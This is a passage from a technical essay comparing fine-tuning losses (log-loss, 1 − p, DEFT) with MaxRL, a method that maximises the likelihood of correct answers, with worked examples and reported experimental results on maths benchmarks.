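Down-weighting improbable answers reduces the penalty on rare slips. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator erred 1% of the time, the average of 1 − p is 0.01 for P, the accurate policy, and 0.505 for Q, which is wrong half the time. Training on this loss would select P, while log-loss selected Q. Constraints on individual answers can make the problem worse. If every demonstrated answer must have a probability of at least 0.005, Q meets the requirement and P violates it on every slip. Hounie and colleagues offer a relaxed version for such outliers, which allows violations with a penalty that the developer sets.

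Minimising 1 − p no longer trains the model to clone the demonstrator. If the demonstrator writes "calculate" 75% of the time and "determine" 25%, copying those frequencies gives an average loss of 0.375, but always writing "calculate" gives 0.25. Wang and colleagues claim in a theorem that the true distribution minimises the losses in this family, but this example contradicts it. With α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model writes "calculate" 90% of the time and "determine" 10%. Always choosing the demonstrator's most frequent answer improves accuracy when that answer is right, but if the demonstrator makes the same mistake more than half the time, the model will always make it. Always choosing one answer also removes the variety that repeated sampling relies on.

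Changing the weights of individual tokens in the loss doesn't solve the problem for long answers either. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for every token-by-token loss, there is some policy class where the loss can amplify misspecification in proportion to answer length.

These losses also do not constrain answers to unseen questions. In the counterexample with strict and lenient rewards, the bad policy gave every demonstrated answer probability 1 but answered every new question wrongly. This policy minimises log-loss, focal loss, GEM, 1 − p, DEFT and direct coverage optimisation, because each reaches its minimum when the demonstrated answers have probability 1. It also meets any requirement that demonstrated answers be likely.

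The choice of loss, like the learning rate, can still affect which of the tied policies training reaches. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B only on maths and tested it on medical questions, where it averaged 43.1% with log-loss and 45.4% with DEFT. This result covers one model and one change of subject, and DEFT's definition does not guarantee the improvement. Hounie and colleagues likewise found fewer severe violations on new examples, but leave a guarantee for finite data to future work.

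### The likelihood of being correct

All these methods except the safety constraints still reward reproducing the demonstration. Suppose a model answers the baker's problem correctly by multiplying with probability 0.3, correctly by counting trays with probability 0.6, and incorrectly with probability 0.1. If the demonstration multiplies, the log-loss on it is 1.20, and training takes probability away from counting trays. The model is correct with probability 0.9, so the log-loss of being correct is 0.11. Training to lower that loss instead would allow the model to use either method.

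Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, trains a model to maximize the likelihood that its answer is correct. It needs a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, but no demonstrations. For each question, the model writes N answers, of which K are correct. The simplest form of ordinary RL adds up the gradients that would make the correct answers more probable and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and skips the question if K is zero.

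This small change gives hard questions more weight. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, ordinary RL gives the gradient of p a weight of 1, exact maximum likelihood gives it 1/p, and MaxRL gives it

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With 16 samples, MaxRL gives a question the model gets right 1% of the time a weight of about 15, compared with 100 under exact maximum likelihood. More samples bring MaxRL closer to exact maximum likelihood. With N samples, it keeps the first N terms of the expansion of −log p, while ordinary RL keeps only the first.

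Dynamic fine-tuning removes a factor of 1/p and MaxRL adds one, yet both reportedly improve performance. These results are compatible because p is the probability of a demonstrated token in dynamic fine-tuning, but the probability of producing an answer that a checker accepts in MaxRL. An improbable token in a demonstration may be an error or an unusual word that the model doesn't need to copy, whereas an improbable answer is worth learning from if a reliable checker has accepted it.

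Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO, a widely used RL method, on single-sample accuracy. It also improved coverage over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

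In a smaller experiment, which trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs, MaxRL improved more slowly at first. Two standard RL methods reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. Both standard methods also lost much of the base model's coverage, so pass@k can also fall with RL, not only with supervised fine-tuning.

In the example with two mark schemes, maximum likelihood selected a policy that was right only 1% of the time. Training with a checker would select the other policy, which is always right. In the counterexample with strict and lenient rewards, using a checker on only the training questions would not rule out the bad policy, because it answers all of them correctly. The developer would have to train on new questions, which is easier with a checker because nobody has to write the answers.

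MaxRL also learns nothing from a question until the model answers it correctly. In a maze task, Tajwar and colleagues first gave the model brief supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed.
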